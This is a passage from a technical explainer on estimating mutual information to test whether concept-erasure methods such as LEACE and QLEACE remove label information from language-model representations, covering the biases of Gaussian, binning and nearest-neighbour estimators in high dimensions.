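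So far we have assumed that the covariances are known. In practice we estimate them from a sample, which makes J too high. Suppose the two classes have the same Gaussian distribution, so the true information is zero. J compares a model with a single covariance matrix to one with a separate matrix for each class. The second model has m unnecessary parameters, but it still fits the sample better because they capture chance differences between the classes.

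In large samples, twice the total gain in log-likelihood from m superfluous parameters follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, whose mean is m. Since J is the gain per sample, these parameters add about m/(2n) nats to the plug-in estimate on average.

A covariance matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries, so fitting a second one adds about d(d+1)/(4n) nats. A result in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix and Optimal Estimation* (Cai, Liang and Zhou, 2013) leads to the same rule. For a fixed number of dimensions, the log-determinant of a sample covariance matrix is too low by about d(d+1)/(2n). A class with share p has only pn samples, so its error is 1/p times as large, but J weights it by p, so each of the two classes contributes d(d+1)/(2n). The pooled matrix cancels one of these contributions, and the factor ½ in J halves the other, leaving d(d+1)/(4n).

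With d = 768 and n = 50,000, the bias is 2.95 nats, over four times the maximum of 0.693. Reducing it to 0.01 nats would take almost 15 million samples. Avitan and colleagues used 7,200 training examples, and the smallest of their 13 language models has 896 dimensions, for which the rule gives a bias of 28 nats.

The pairwise bounds have the same problem, though it is harder to notice. In the 768-dimensional case, the estimated Bhattacharyya distance between two identical classes is about 2.95. The supposed lower bound is then 0.64 nats, 93% of the maximum, although the true information is zero. Unlike an estimate of 2.95 nats, which is impossible, this value could be mistaken for a sign that erasure failed badly.

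The bias is predictable, so one could subtract it. For Gaussian data, Cai and colleagues give the exact correction to the log-determinant for any d up to n, and Ince and colleagues use a similar one. Subtracting the bias works very well in the example with two identical classes, because the chi-square distribution implies that the corrected estimate varies by only about 0.008 nats from sample to sample.

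But the correction depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. The bias is proportional to E‖x‖⁴ − d, where x is the representation after centring and whitening. In a 768-dimensional Gaussian, the standard deviation of the squared length ‖x‖² is 5% of its mean. If the standard deviation were 20% of the mean in both classes, the bias would be 3.06 nats instead of 2.95. Subtracting 2.95 would leave 0.11 nats of apparent information, and testing the same fitted matrices on more data would not reveal the mistake.

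Cai and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate a log-determinant consistently unless d/n tends to zero. When d exceeds n, this remains true even if all coordinates are known to be uncorrelated and to have the same variance. Comparing two similar classes is easier than estimating either determinant, because much of the error cancels. But when a class has fewer samples than dimensions, its sample covariance matrix has determinant zero and J is infinite.

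### Shrinkage and held-out evaluation

Shrinkage is a common remedy for noisy covariances. It replaces each class's sample covariance matrix with a weighted average of that matrix and a simpler one. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) fitted a Gaussian to BERT's representations of the words in each grammatical class, such as past-tense verbs. They used a Bayesian (inverse-Wishart) prior over the covariance matrices, which shrinks the estimates and prevents singular matrices when a class has fewer words than dimensions.

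Shrinkage makes the matrices usable but does not make J reliable. Suppose we shrink both class covariances toward the pooled covariance with weight w. Their difference D becomes (1−w)D, so by the small-difference formula J is multiplied by (1−w)², whether the difference is real or due to chance. Setting w = 0.82 reduces a bias of 2.95 nats to 0.1, but also reduces a real 0.1 nats to about 0.003. We can therefore make the estimate almost as small as we like by choosing w.

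Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to turn the fitted Gaussians into a classifier, a method known as quadratic discriminant analysis. They then measure the classifier's average cross-entropy loss on held-out data, rather than using the plug-in formula. As with any classifier, the label's entropy minus this loss estimates a lower bound on the mutual information. If the classes aren't Gaussian, the bound is still valid but looser.

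Overfitting lowers the held-out estimate instead of raising it. With two identical 768-dimensional Gaussian classes and 50,000 training samples, the unshrunk classifier often assigns a high probability to one class even though the data can't distinguish them, and its held-out estimate would be roughly −1.5 nats. Choosing the shrinkage weight on separate validation data can reduce this loss and tighten the bound.

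Using fewer dimensions also helps. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that, on average across languages, 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions were enough to capture a reasonable amount of the encoded information about grammar. With 35 dimensions and 50,000 samples, even the plug-in bias is only 0.006 nats. The dimensions must be chosen using separate data, though, or the selection introduces another bias. By the data processing inequality, the information in a subset is only a lower bound on the information in the whole representation.

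The Gaussian classifier can also miss much of the remaining information. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) compared it with linear classifiers trained to work on many different subsets of dimensions in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*. They tested 29 combinations of language and grammatical property on multilingual BERT, using subsets of 10 to 500 dimensions. The linear classifiers generally gave higher lower bounds on the mutual information, even though the Gaussian classifier is quadratic and can represent any linear one. They note that the Gaussian classifier performs poorly when some dimensions are far from Gaussian. A low held-out value is therefore no evidence that the erasure worked, because it may come from a bad model of the classes.

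### Erasing differences in covariance

Another way to test what covariances reveal is to remove the covariance differences between classes and see how much worse a nonlinear classifier does. Avitan and colleagues did this as a preliminary step for their own eraser. After applying LEACE, they deleted the two directions in which the class variances differed most, then trained a new MLP for each of the 39 combinations of language model and concept.

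| Concept | Constant guess | MLP after LEACE | MLP after deleting two more directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |

On average, the MLP's advantage over a constant guess fell from 18.6 to 8.9 percentage points. In Mistral 7B, its accuracy on sycophancy fell from 92.0% to 55.1%, no better than a constant guess, but its accuracy on safety barely changed (82.5% to 81.1%). So two directions contained nearly all the information about sycophancy that the MLP could find. Most of the information it used for gender was in other directions.

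Deleting directions doesn't cleanly separate covariance from other information, because it removes everything along those directions, including any differences in the shape of the distributions. Differences in covariance may also remain in the other directions. Avitan and colleagues rank directions by the absolute difference in variance, but the information depends on the relative difference. A direction with variances of 0.01 and 0.04 is as informative as one with variances of 1 and 4, yet they would rank it near the bottom. They report that deleting more directions did not make the concept harder to predict and began to damage other information.

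In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) extend the theorem behind LEACE to show that if all classes have the same mean and covariance, no quadratic predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss. Their method, QLEACE, shifts and linearly transforms each class so that all classes have exactly the same mean and covariance, with the smallest possible mean squared change.

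In one dimension, the common standard deviation is the average of the class standard deviations. For variances 1 and 4 it is 1.5, so QLEACE scales the first class by 1.5 and the second by 0.75. If both classes are Gaussian, they now have the same distribution and no information remains. QLEACE also removes all the information from the four points, because it moves both classes to 4 ± 2.5.

But QLEACE applies a different transformation to each class, so it can add information about the label, as can the version of LEACE that uses labels. Quirke and Belrose describe how this can happen with images. All images lie in a cube whose sides are the allowed pixel ranges, and QLEACE turns this cube into a differently shaped box for each class. A sufficiently flexible network can learn to identify the class from the shape of its box.

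They tested whether this happens by erasing the class label from the pixels of small images and training image classifiers on the result. They measured difficulty by the description length, the area under the curve of validation loss against training set size. A lower value means that the label is easier to learn. These are their averages over five runs on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with normalised pixels:

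| Network | Unedited images | LEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 (image transformer) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (modern convolutional network) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

For the MLP and LeNet, QLEACE made the label much harder to learn than LEACE did. For ConvNeXt V2, it made the label far easier to learn than it was from the unedited images, which Quirke and Belrose call backfiring. Early in training, both modern networks, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2, did worse on the QLEACE images than on any others. After about 16 epochs (passes through the training data), their loss suddenly dropped and ended below the loss on unedited images. Swin V2's slow start kept its description length high, so the backfiring can't be seen from description length alone. Simple networks can also backfire, as all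 MLPs with two or three layers did on CIFARNet, another image dataset.

An attacker who stopped training after ten epochs would have concluded that QLEACE was the best eraser. QLEACE also needs the label of every input it edits, so it cannot be used on new inputs whose labels are unknown.

Quirke and Belrose tried two alternatives. ALF-QLEACE applies the same projection to every input, so it can't add information about the label, but it removes only some of the differences in covariance. In most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though LEACE is its first step. For ConvNeXt V2, the description length was 4.92, slightly below the 5.09 for unedited images. The other alternative uses gradient-based optimisation to adjust the images directly until the class means and covariances nearly match. It raised the description length for all four networks, but it doesn't produce an eraser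 that can be applied to new images. They conclude that known methods of quadratic erasure are unreliable.

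## How do binning and nearest-neighbour estimators handle a discrete label?

Binning and nearest-neighbour methods estimate mutual information by counting points. Unlike the Gaussian formulas, they do not assume that each class has a particular shape.

### Binning

Binning divides the representation space into B cells, called bins, and replaces each representation with the bin that contains it. The bin and the label are both discrete, so counts can stand in for probabilities. Suppose that n_b of the n samples lie in bin b, n_k belong to class k, and n_bk do both. The estimate is

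Î = Σ_b Σ_k (n_bk / n) · ln[n · n_bk / (n_b · n_k)].

The logarithm compares the number of class-k points in a bin with n_b · n_k / n, the number we would expect if the bin and the label were independent.

This estimate has two errors with opposite signs. Bins discard detail, which can only reduce the information about the label. In the running example, splitting the informative axis at zero preserves 0.45 of the 0.53 nats. Chance differences between the counts push the estimate up, as they do with fitted covariances. A table of bins and classes has (B−1)(K−1) more free parameters than independence requires, so the upward bias is about

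(B−1)(K−1) / (2n).

With 100 bins and 10,000 samples, finite sampling biases the estimate upward by about 0.005 nats for a binary label and 0.084 nats for 18 part-of-speech tags. Binning also discards information, which lowers the estimate. Either error can be larger, so a binned estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

Depending on the bin size, the estimate can range from zero to the entropy of the sample's labels, H(Z). With only one bin, n_b = n and n_bk = n_k, so every logarithm is zero and so is the estimate. If the sample is fixed and the bins shrink until each contains at most one point, every occupied bin has n_b = n_bk = 1, and the estimate is the average of ln(n/n_k), which is H(Z). Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, note that the method converges to the true value if the sample first grows without limit and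 the bins then shrink.

### Grids in many dimensions

In 768 dimensions, a grid with two bins per coordinate has 2⁷⁶⁸ cells, or about 10²³¹. No data set is large enough to put two points in a typical cell, so each point's cell determines its label, and the estimate equals the label entropy H(Z). This happens before erasure, after erasure, and even when labels are assigned at random.

The problem appears well below 768 dimensions. Suppose the representation is 20 coordinates of pure noise, each split at zero, and the label is balanced and binary. With 50,000 samples, about 95% of the points are alone in their bin, and the estimate averages 0.68 nats, 98% of the maximum. The bias formula does not apply here because it assumes many points per bin.

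Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, tested how soon there are too few points per cell as the number of coordinates grows. They drew 1,000 vectors with independent binary coordinates and estimated their entropy from the counts. The estimates were too low from about seven coordinates upward and eventually levelled off at the logarithm of the sample size. They conclude that 10,000 samples are enough for about ten binary neurons.

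Binning a single number computed from the representation, such as a classifier's score, avoids the grid. If the classifier and the bins come from separate data, this estimates a lower bound on I(X;Z), apart from the small upward bias. The estimate leaves out any information the classifier has not learned to use.

### What binned activations measure

Researchers have binned whole layers to follow what networks learn during training. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) describes the best-known experiment, on a small network with 4,096 possible inputs. The experimenters divided each neuron's output into 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1, then calculated each layer's mutual information with the input and with the label. Information about the label rose quickly at first, and later information about the input slowly fell. The paper calls this later phase compression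 and links it to the network's ability to generalise.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the true information about the input cannot fall in such a network. The network is deterministic and, for almost all weights, injective, so each layer always has the full ln 4096 ≈ 8.3 nats. When they made the bins smaller, the falling curves approached this constant. (For continuous inputs, the true value is infinite.)

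Training changes how many points share a bin. Goldfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a little Gaussian noise to every neuron, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. The mutual information fell when inputs from the same class moved close together. When they constrained the weights to keep the points spread out, the compression disappeared, yet test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. Binned estimates had been tracking geometric clustering, which was apparently not necessary for generalisation.

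They also examined a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. Even with two bins per neuron, nearly all of the 10,000 test images fell in separate cells, in every layer and throughout training. A binned estimate of the information about the digit would therefore have been close to its maximum everywhere.

Information about a label is always finite, so a binned estimate can be accurate in a few dimensions. But the estimate still depends on the representation's geometry. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates this with four clusters of points, one per class. The estimate equals the label's entropy, H(Z), if each cluster has its own bins, but is close to zero if one bin covers all the clusters, even though the classes are just as easy to separate. Shrinking the whole representation by a constant factor has the same effect as widening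 the bins.

Fixed bins are unsafe for judging an eraser because multiplying every representation by 0.01 removes no information but can reduce a binned estimate from H(Z) to zero. Basirat, Geiger and Roth (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective on Information Plane Analysis*, observed a similar effect in trained networks. A penalty on large weights shrank the points in a two-neuron layer from an area of about 47 by 69 to about 7 by 7, and the entropy measured with bins of width 0.5 fell. They also used bins one tenth as wide as each neuron's range, which give estimates that change with clustering but not with scale. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that equal-width bins and bins adapted to the data gave clearly different results for the same network.

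Kernel density estimators smooth the data by replacing each point with a small Gaussian cloud, but this does not avoid the problem. Geiger notes that the cloud's width plays the same role as the bin size. In one study in Geiger's review, such an estimator gave an estimate of about 1 bit of information about the digit in the last layer of a network that classified 96.9% of digits correctly. For ten equally common classes, that accuracy requires at least 3.0 bits, so the estimate was far too low. Comparing an estimate with a classifier's accuracy is an easy check that would have caught this error.

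Nothnagel and Geiger avoided binning by training 375 networks with binary neurons. They analysed only layers narrow enough for reliable counts. Compression was common in these networks, but it did not consistently go with better generalisation.

### From neighbour distances to entropy

Nearest-neighbour methods use the distances between neighbouring points to measure density, so they don't need a fixed grid. Neighbours are closer together where points are dense. The Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator, published in 1987, computes an entropy estimate from these distances.

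Take a sample point x_i, and let ε_i be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other n − 1 points. Let P_i be the probability that a new point would fall within this distance. We can't observe P_i, but we do know its distribution. Around x_i, draw the ball that just reaches one of the other points. The probability of landing inside that ball is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, whatever the density, for the same reason that percentiles are uniform. P_i is therefore the k-th smallest of n − 1 uniform numbers, and its average logarithm is

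E[ln P_i] = ψ(k) − ψ(n).

Here ψ is the digamma function. It satisfies ψ(1) ≈ −0.577 and ψ(j+1) = ψ(j) + 1/j, so it is close to ln j for large j.

Now assume that the density f is constant inside the ball. Then P_i ≈ f(x_i) · c_d · ε_i^d, where c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Taking logarithms and replacing ln P_i with its average gives

ln f(x_i) ≈ ψ(k) − ψ(n) − ln c_d − d ln ε_i.

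The entropy is the average of −ln f, so the estimate is

ĥ(X) = ψ(n) − ψ(k) + ln c_d + (d/n) Σ ln ε_i.

Assuming a constant density is the only approximation, but the factor d magnifies errors in the distances. In 768 dimensions, overestimating every distance by 1% adds 7.6 nats to the estimate.

### Two continuous variables

The mutual information of two continuous variables X and Y is h(X) + h(Y) − h(X,Y). Estimating each entropy separately with the same number of neighbours, k, would leave errors that do not cancel. Neighbours in the joint space are farther away than neighbours in X or Y alone, so the three estimates would average the density over balls of different sizes.

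Kraskov and colleagues solved this with an estimator now called KSG, after their initials. The entropy formula holds for any k, and k can differ from point to point. So they fix the distance and let the number of neighbours vary:

1. Define the distance between two pairs (x, y) as the larger of their distances in x and in y.
2. For each point, find the distance ε_i to its k-th nearest neighbour in this joint space.
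3. Count the points whose x-value is closer than ε_i, and call this number n_x. Do the same for y to get n_y.

The distance ε_i then reaches the (n_x + 1)-th neighbour in X and the (n_y + 1)-th in Y. (This is exact for one of the two variables and approximate for the other.) All the terms with volumes and distances cancel, leaving

Î = ψ(k) + ψ(n) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)].

A small k keeps the balls small but makes the estimate noisier. Kraskov and colleagues recommend k between 2 and 4 for measuring information, and a much larger k for testing independence. In their simulations with independent variables, the estimate was always zero up to statistical noise. They conjectured, without proof, that this holds for all independent variables.

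### Ross's estimator for a discrete label

For a discrete label, mutual information is the average of ln f(x|z) − ln f(x), where f(x|z) is the density of the representations in class z. Ross estimates both densities at each point, using the same distance for both.

Let n_z be the number of samples in the point's own class, including the point itself. Find its k-th nearest neighbour within that class. Then let m be the number of other points, of any class, that are at most as far away as this neighbour, including the neighbour. The neighbour is k-th among n_z points and m-th among all n, so the entropy argument gives

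ln f(x|z) ≈ ψ(k) − ψ(n_z) − ln c_d − d ln ε,

ln f(x) ≈ ψ(m) − ψ(n) − ln c_d − d ln ε.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the term for this point:

ψ(n) − ψ(n_z) + ψ(k) − ψ(m).

The estimate is the average over all points. Since ψ is close to the logarithm, each term is roughly ln[(k/n_z) / (m/n)]. This compares the share of the class inside the ball with the share of all points inside it.

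Suppose there are n = 12 points, of which n_z = 6 are in the same class as a given point, and k = 3. If the point's third-nearest neighbour within the class is its sixth-nearest overall, then m = 6. Half of these neighbours belong to the class, just as half of all points do, and the term is close to zero, at −0.047. If the three nearest neighbours all belong to the class, then m = 3 and the term is 0.737, slightly above ln 2 = 0.693 because the sample is small.

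Because m is always at least k, each term is at most ψ(n) − ψ(n_z). Unlike the Gaussian plug-in estimate, the estimate therefore can't be noticeably higher than H(Z) in a large sample.

Ross's estimator also has no bias when an erasure is perfect. If X and Z are independent and no two distances tie, its expected value is exactly zero, for any number of dimensions and any k smaller than the size of every class. Suppose P is again the probability of landing within distance ε. The neighbour is the k-th nearest of the n_z − 1 other points in the class, so ln P averages ψ(k) − ψ(n_z). Under independence, the ranks of the class's points don't depend on the distances, so for a given m, ln P averages ψ(m) − ψ(n). Averaging the second expression over m must give the first, so the expected term is zero. In the example with 12 points, m can take any value from 3 to 9, and the terms average to zero when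 weighted by their probabilities.

An estimate of zero can also come from a mistake in coding the labels. KSG reduces to Ross's formula if one codes the classes as numbers so far apart that a point's k nearest joint neighbours all have its label. But if one codes the two classes in the running example as 0 and 1, the labels are too close together. Two representations in 768 dimensions are typically about 39 apart, so a difference of 1 in the label never affects which points are neighbours. Then n_x = k − 1, and every other point counts as close in the label, so n_y = n − 1. The KSG estimate is ψ(k) + ψ(n) − ψ(k) − ψ(n) = 0 whatever the true mutual information is, which would look like perfect erasure.

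### Ross's comparison with binning

Ross compared the estimator with binning on one-dimensional data for which the true mutual information was known. The data had three classes, whose densities were bell curves in one test and square waves in the other. For each test, Ross drew 100 data sets of 10,000 points and tried every bin size, putting the same number of points in each bin.

The best bin contained about 100 points for the square waves and about 600 for the bell curves. The two tests had the same sample size and class proportions, so a user could not have used either to choose the bin size. The best size is where the two errors of binning cancel. The upward error is about 0.010 nats with 100 points per bin and 0.002 with 600, by the bias formula, but the downward error depends on the unknown shape of the densities. The nearest-neighbour estimator with k = 3 worked well in both tests,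 and no single bin size beat it in both.

This is good evidence against binning in one dimension, where binning should work best. We can infer little from it about how accurate nearest-neighbour estimators are for a whole layer. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives about 20 dimensions as a practical limit for KSG.

### Repeated representations

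All these derivations assume that no two representations are identical. But fastText gives every occurrence of a word the same vector, and an eraser can map different inputs to the same representation.

Suppose 10,000 words include 2,500 nouns, and one particular noun occurs 100 times. For each occurrence, the third-nearest noun is at distance zero, but so are all 99 other occurrences of the word. With k = 3 and m = 99, Ross's term is −2.28 nats. The correct value is ln(10,000/2,500) = 1.39 nats, because this word is always a noun.

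Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures*, designed an estimator for such cases. Like KSG, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space. If that distance is zero, it replaces k with k̃, the number of other samples with exactly the same representation and label. Otherwise k̃ = k. It then counts the other points within the distance in each variable, including those exactly on the boundary, and calculates

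ψ(k̃) + ln n − ln(n_x + 1) − ln(n_z,i + 1).

Here n_x is the count for the representation and n_z,i is the count for the label. For the word that is always a noun, k̃ and n_x are both 99, and the term is 1.37, which is almost exactly right. When all the data are discrete, the method amounts to counting frequencies. Gao and colleagues also prove that the estimate converges to the true value for most mixtures of discrete and continuous data, as long as k grows with n, but more slowly.

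The condition on k matters in practice because the estimate can be far too low when k is small. Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, observe that once the counts include the boundary, adding 1 to them is often a mistake for continuous data. Suppose two balanced classes are completely separate and k = 3. Each point then has n_x = 3, and the formula gives ψ(3) − ln 4 + ln 2 = 0.23 nats, while the true value is 0.69. With k = 100, it gives 0.68. Gao and colleagues say their method recovers Ross's estimator when the label is discrete and the other variable is continuous, but the two can differ a lot for small k.

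Mesner and Shalizi also found a kind of tie that the rule does not handle. With discrete data, many points can be at the same nonzero distance from x_i. In a layer of binary neurons, for example, ten points might each differ from x_i in exactly one neuron. With k = 3, the rule keeps k̃ = 3 but includes all ten points in n_x, so the estimate is too low. Their correction sets k̃ to the number of joint neighbours at or within that distance.

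A simpler remedy, which Kraskov and colleagues use, is to add noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ to the data. With a discrete label, one can add the noise to the representation alone and then apply Ross's formula. The 100 copies of the word become distinct points close together, all labelled as nouns, so m equals k and the term is 1.39. Gao and colleagues found that adding noise worked less well than their own method, but in the test where they report noise levels, they used 0.5 to 0.7, which is large enough to blur the data.

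In one of their experiments, half the data came from a correlated Gaussian and half from four discrete points. Only their estimator became more accurate as the sample grew. In other experiments, with four and six dimensions in total, a grid did very badly because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Foresti and colleagues included these distributions in their 2026 benchmark because researchers have rarely tested estimators on such mixtures.

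None of these methods distinguishes repeated vectors that are independent observations from those that are duplicates. A hundred occurrences of a word in different sentences are evidence about how people use it. But if a data set contains four copies of every text, the three nearest neighbours of each copy are the other three, which have the same label. With k = 3, Ross's estimate (after adding tiny noise) is then about H(Z), even if someone labelled the texts by flipping a coin. Several photographs of the same person can cause a milder version of this error. It is therefore important to remove duplicates first, and to look for a photograph's neighbours only among photographs of other people.

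## Why do nearest-neighbour estimates fail in high dimensions?

Nearest-neighbour estimators assume that the density is constant within the distance to a point's k-th neighbour. That is reasonable if the neighbour is close, but in many dimensions even the nearest points are far away. Suppose 50,000 points evenly fill a cube with sides of length 1. A cubic neighbourhood that holds three of them on average has a volume of 3/50,000, so in d dimensions its sides have length (3/50,000)^(1/d). This length is 0.008 in two dimensions, 0.38 in 10, 0.91 in 100 and 0.99 in 768.

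### How fast the error shrinks

The error from a wide neighbourhood depends on the shape of the density. A constant slope causes no error, because the density is higher on one side of the point by as much as it is lower on the other. Curvature causes an error proportional to r² in a neighbourhood of radius r, because its effects on opposite sides don't cancel. In d dimensions, r shrinks like n^(−1/d) as the sample size n grows, so this error shrinks like n^(−2/d).

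Edges, where the density suddenly drops to zero, cause larger errors. If a point's neighbourhood crosses an edge, part of it is empty, and the resulting error at that point does not shrink with r. The share of points this close to an edge does shrink in proportion to r, so edges contribute an overall error of order n^(−1/d).

Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016) made this argument rigorous in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*. Up to logarithmic factors, the bias is at most of order n^(−1/d) for the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimator of a d-dimensional variable, and at most of order n^(−1/(d_x+d_y)) for the KSG estimator, where d_x and d_y are the dimensions of the two variables. The variance of both is at most of order 1/n in any fixed dimension. The theorems apply to versions of the estimators that discard points whose neighbours are too far away. They also require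 the density to be bounded, to stay above some positive constant wherever it is positive, and to have bounded second derivatives except on edges of finite area.

Zhao and Lai (2018) pointed out in *Analysis of KNN Information Estimators for Smooth Distributions* that the last condition excludes Gaussians. They proved that the entropy bias for smooth densities with thin tails is at most of order n^(−2/(d+2)), again up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations with six-dimensional Gaussian data, the bias shrank like n^(−0.25), which matches this rate for d = 6.

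If the bias shrinks at exactly these rates, halving it requires multiplying the sample size by the following factors:

| Dimensions | Density with edges, n^(−1/d) | Smooth density with thin tails, n^(−2/(d+2)) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 768 | about 10²³¹ | about 10¹¹⁶ |

A more sophisticated entropy estimator would not help much in general. *The Nearest Neighbor Information Estimator is Adaptively Near Minimax Rate-Optimal* (Jiao, Gao and Han, 2017) shows that the nearest-neighbour method's worst-case error is within logarithmic factors of the best possible for densities of a given smoothness. For densities with bounded second derivatives, the best possible rate is also about n^(−2/(d+2)).

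However, these rates are only a rough guide for a discrete label, because the theorems about KSG require two continuous variables. Ross's estimator subtracts two log densities measured at the same distance, so much of the error cancels, and all of it cancels if the representation and the label are independent. An example makes it easier to see how much error remains when they are dependent.

### Distances in the running example

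In the running example, two classes of 768-dimensional Gaussian points have means 3 apart. For two points from the same class, the difference in each coordinate has variance 2, and its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Summing the squares over 768 coordinates gives a squared distance with mean 1,536 and standard deviation √(8 · 768) ≈ 78. If the points come from different classes, the mean rises by 3² = 9, so the random variation in squared distance is nearly nine times as large as the effect of the label. The typical distance is 39.2 within a class and 39.3 between classes.

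As the number of independent coordinates grows, all distances between points become nearly equal relative to their size, an effect statisticians call distance concentration. Chan and Hall (2009), in *Robust nearest-neighbor methods for classifying high-dimensional data*, describe how noise from uninformative coordinates can then obscure the few that matter to a classifier.

With 50,000 samples, a point's third-nearest neighbour in its own class is about 36 away. Within that distance, only about 62% of the points belong to the same class, compared with 50% by chance. Calculated from the distribution of the distances, Ross's estimate with k = 3 averages about 0.21 nats, although the true value is 0.53 nats and a linear classifier is right 93.3% of the time. Raising the estimate to 0.4 nats would take more than 10²⁶ samples.

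The estimate is too low because it uses the class proportions across a wide ball instead of those at its centre. This is like predicting the label with a blurred classifier, which must have a higher cross-entropy loss than the best one. The comparison is only approximate for Ross's method, because the ball's radius depends slightly on the point's class. The error is easy to miss because the estimate varies by less than 0.01 nats between datasets of 50,000 samples, so repeating the experiment would give almost the same wrong answer.

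An estimate of 0.21 nats still shows that some dependence exists, but weaker dependence can go undetected. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) added uninformative coordinates to two Gaussian classes with means 1 apart. The KL divergence between the classes stayed constant, but the power of a kernel-based test for a difference between them fell with dimension, whatever kernel width they chose.

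Tests that count neighbours are inefficient even in low dimensions. According to *Asymptotic Distribution and Detection Thresholds for Two-Sample Tests Based on Geometric Graphs* (2015), the smallest difference they can detect shrinks with the sample size n as n^(−1/4) in up to eight dimensions, whereas the usual parametric rate is n^(−1/2). Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes 16 times as many samples, rather than four times as many. Kanekar (2025) proves in *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph* that using more neighbours makes such tests more powerful. This supports Kraskov and colleagues' advice to use a larger k for testing independence than for estimating mutual information.

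### Classes that differ in spread

Neighbours can be even more misleading when the classes have equal means, as they do after LEACE. Ghosh, Ghoshal and colleagues (2024), in *On high-dimensional modifications of the nearest neighbor classifier*, simulated two Gaussian classes centred at zero, one with variance 1 in every coordinate and the other with variance 4. The lowest possible error rate approaches zero as d grows, but a classifier that copied the label of the nearest training point was wrong almost half the time in high dimensions.

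The squared distance between two points is about 2d if both are from the narrow class, 5d if they are from different classes and 8d if both are from the wide class. A wide point is therefore closer to every narrow point than to any other wide point, so the classifier assigns every point to the narrow class.

Ross's estimator also fails on these data. With d = 768, k = 3 and 5,000 samples per class, it gives about −3.1 nats, although the representation determines the label almost perfectly and the true value is close to 0.69. The nearest neighbours of a narrow point all share its label, so m = 3 and the point contributes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the average. For a wide point, all 5,000 narrow points are closer than its third-nearest wide point, so m = 5,003 and the point contributes −6.90. Because mutual information cannot be negative, a user might treat the estimate as zero and report a perfect erasure.

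Ghosh and colleagues repaired the classifier by subtracting half the average distance within a class from each distance to that class. The modified classifier did very well on this example at high d, but it did poorly when one class was Gaussian and the other was heavy-tailed with the same mean and covariance.

### Strong dependence is a separate problem

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) proved in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* that the number of samples nearest-neighbour estimators need also grows exponentially with the mutual information itself. When both variables are single numbers, the KSG estimate from n samples can't be much higher than ln n, so measuring I nats to within ε takes at least e^(I−ε) samples, up to a constant factor.

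This matters for two continuous variables because their mutual information has no upper limit. If Y equals X plus noise of width η, the information grows like ln(1/η) as η shrinks. But a label with K classes has at most ln K nats of information, so the exponential factor is at most e^(ln K) = K. For 18 part-of-speech tags, that limit is 18, and any real data set has more samples than that. The running example contains only 0.53 nats, and the estimate fails there because of the 767 coordinates of noise.

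Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan blame the assumption of constant density, which fails when the data lie close to a line or curve. Their correction fits a tilted box to each point's k neighbours using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. This greatly improved estimates for two strongly related variables. In 768 dimensions, however, a box fitted to fewer than 768 neighbours has no volume, so the correction is impractical.

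### Test the estimator before the erasure

In both examples, the estimator misses information that is present. A low estimate after erasure can therefore mean either that the eraser worked or that the estimator fails to detect the information that remains. A simple check is to apply the same estimator, with the same k and sample size, to the unedited representation. If the estimate falls clearly below the lower bound implied by a classifier's accuracy, the estimator has failed, and its value after erasure is weak evidence of whether the eraser worked.

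In the running example, the classifier's 93.3% accuracy implies at least 0.65 bits of mutual information. Ross's estimate is 0.30 bits, so it fails the lower-bound check. After LEACE, the estimate would fall to about zero, which would be correct only because no information remains in this example.

Passing the check is necessary but not sufficient. Before erasure, most of the information might be in a large difference between the class means, which nearest-neighbour estimates can detect. LEACE removes this difference but may leave differences in spread, which these estimates detect poorly. A stricter check is to plant a signal in the erased representation by shuffling the labels to remove any real dependence, then rescaling some coordinates for one of the shuffled classes to create a new one. If a nonlinear classifier finds the planted signal and the estimator does not, a low estimate for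 the real labels is not evidence of erasure.

### Reducing the dimension

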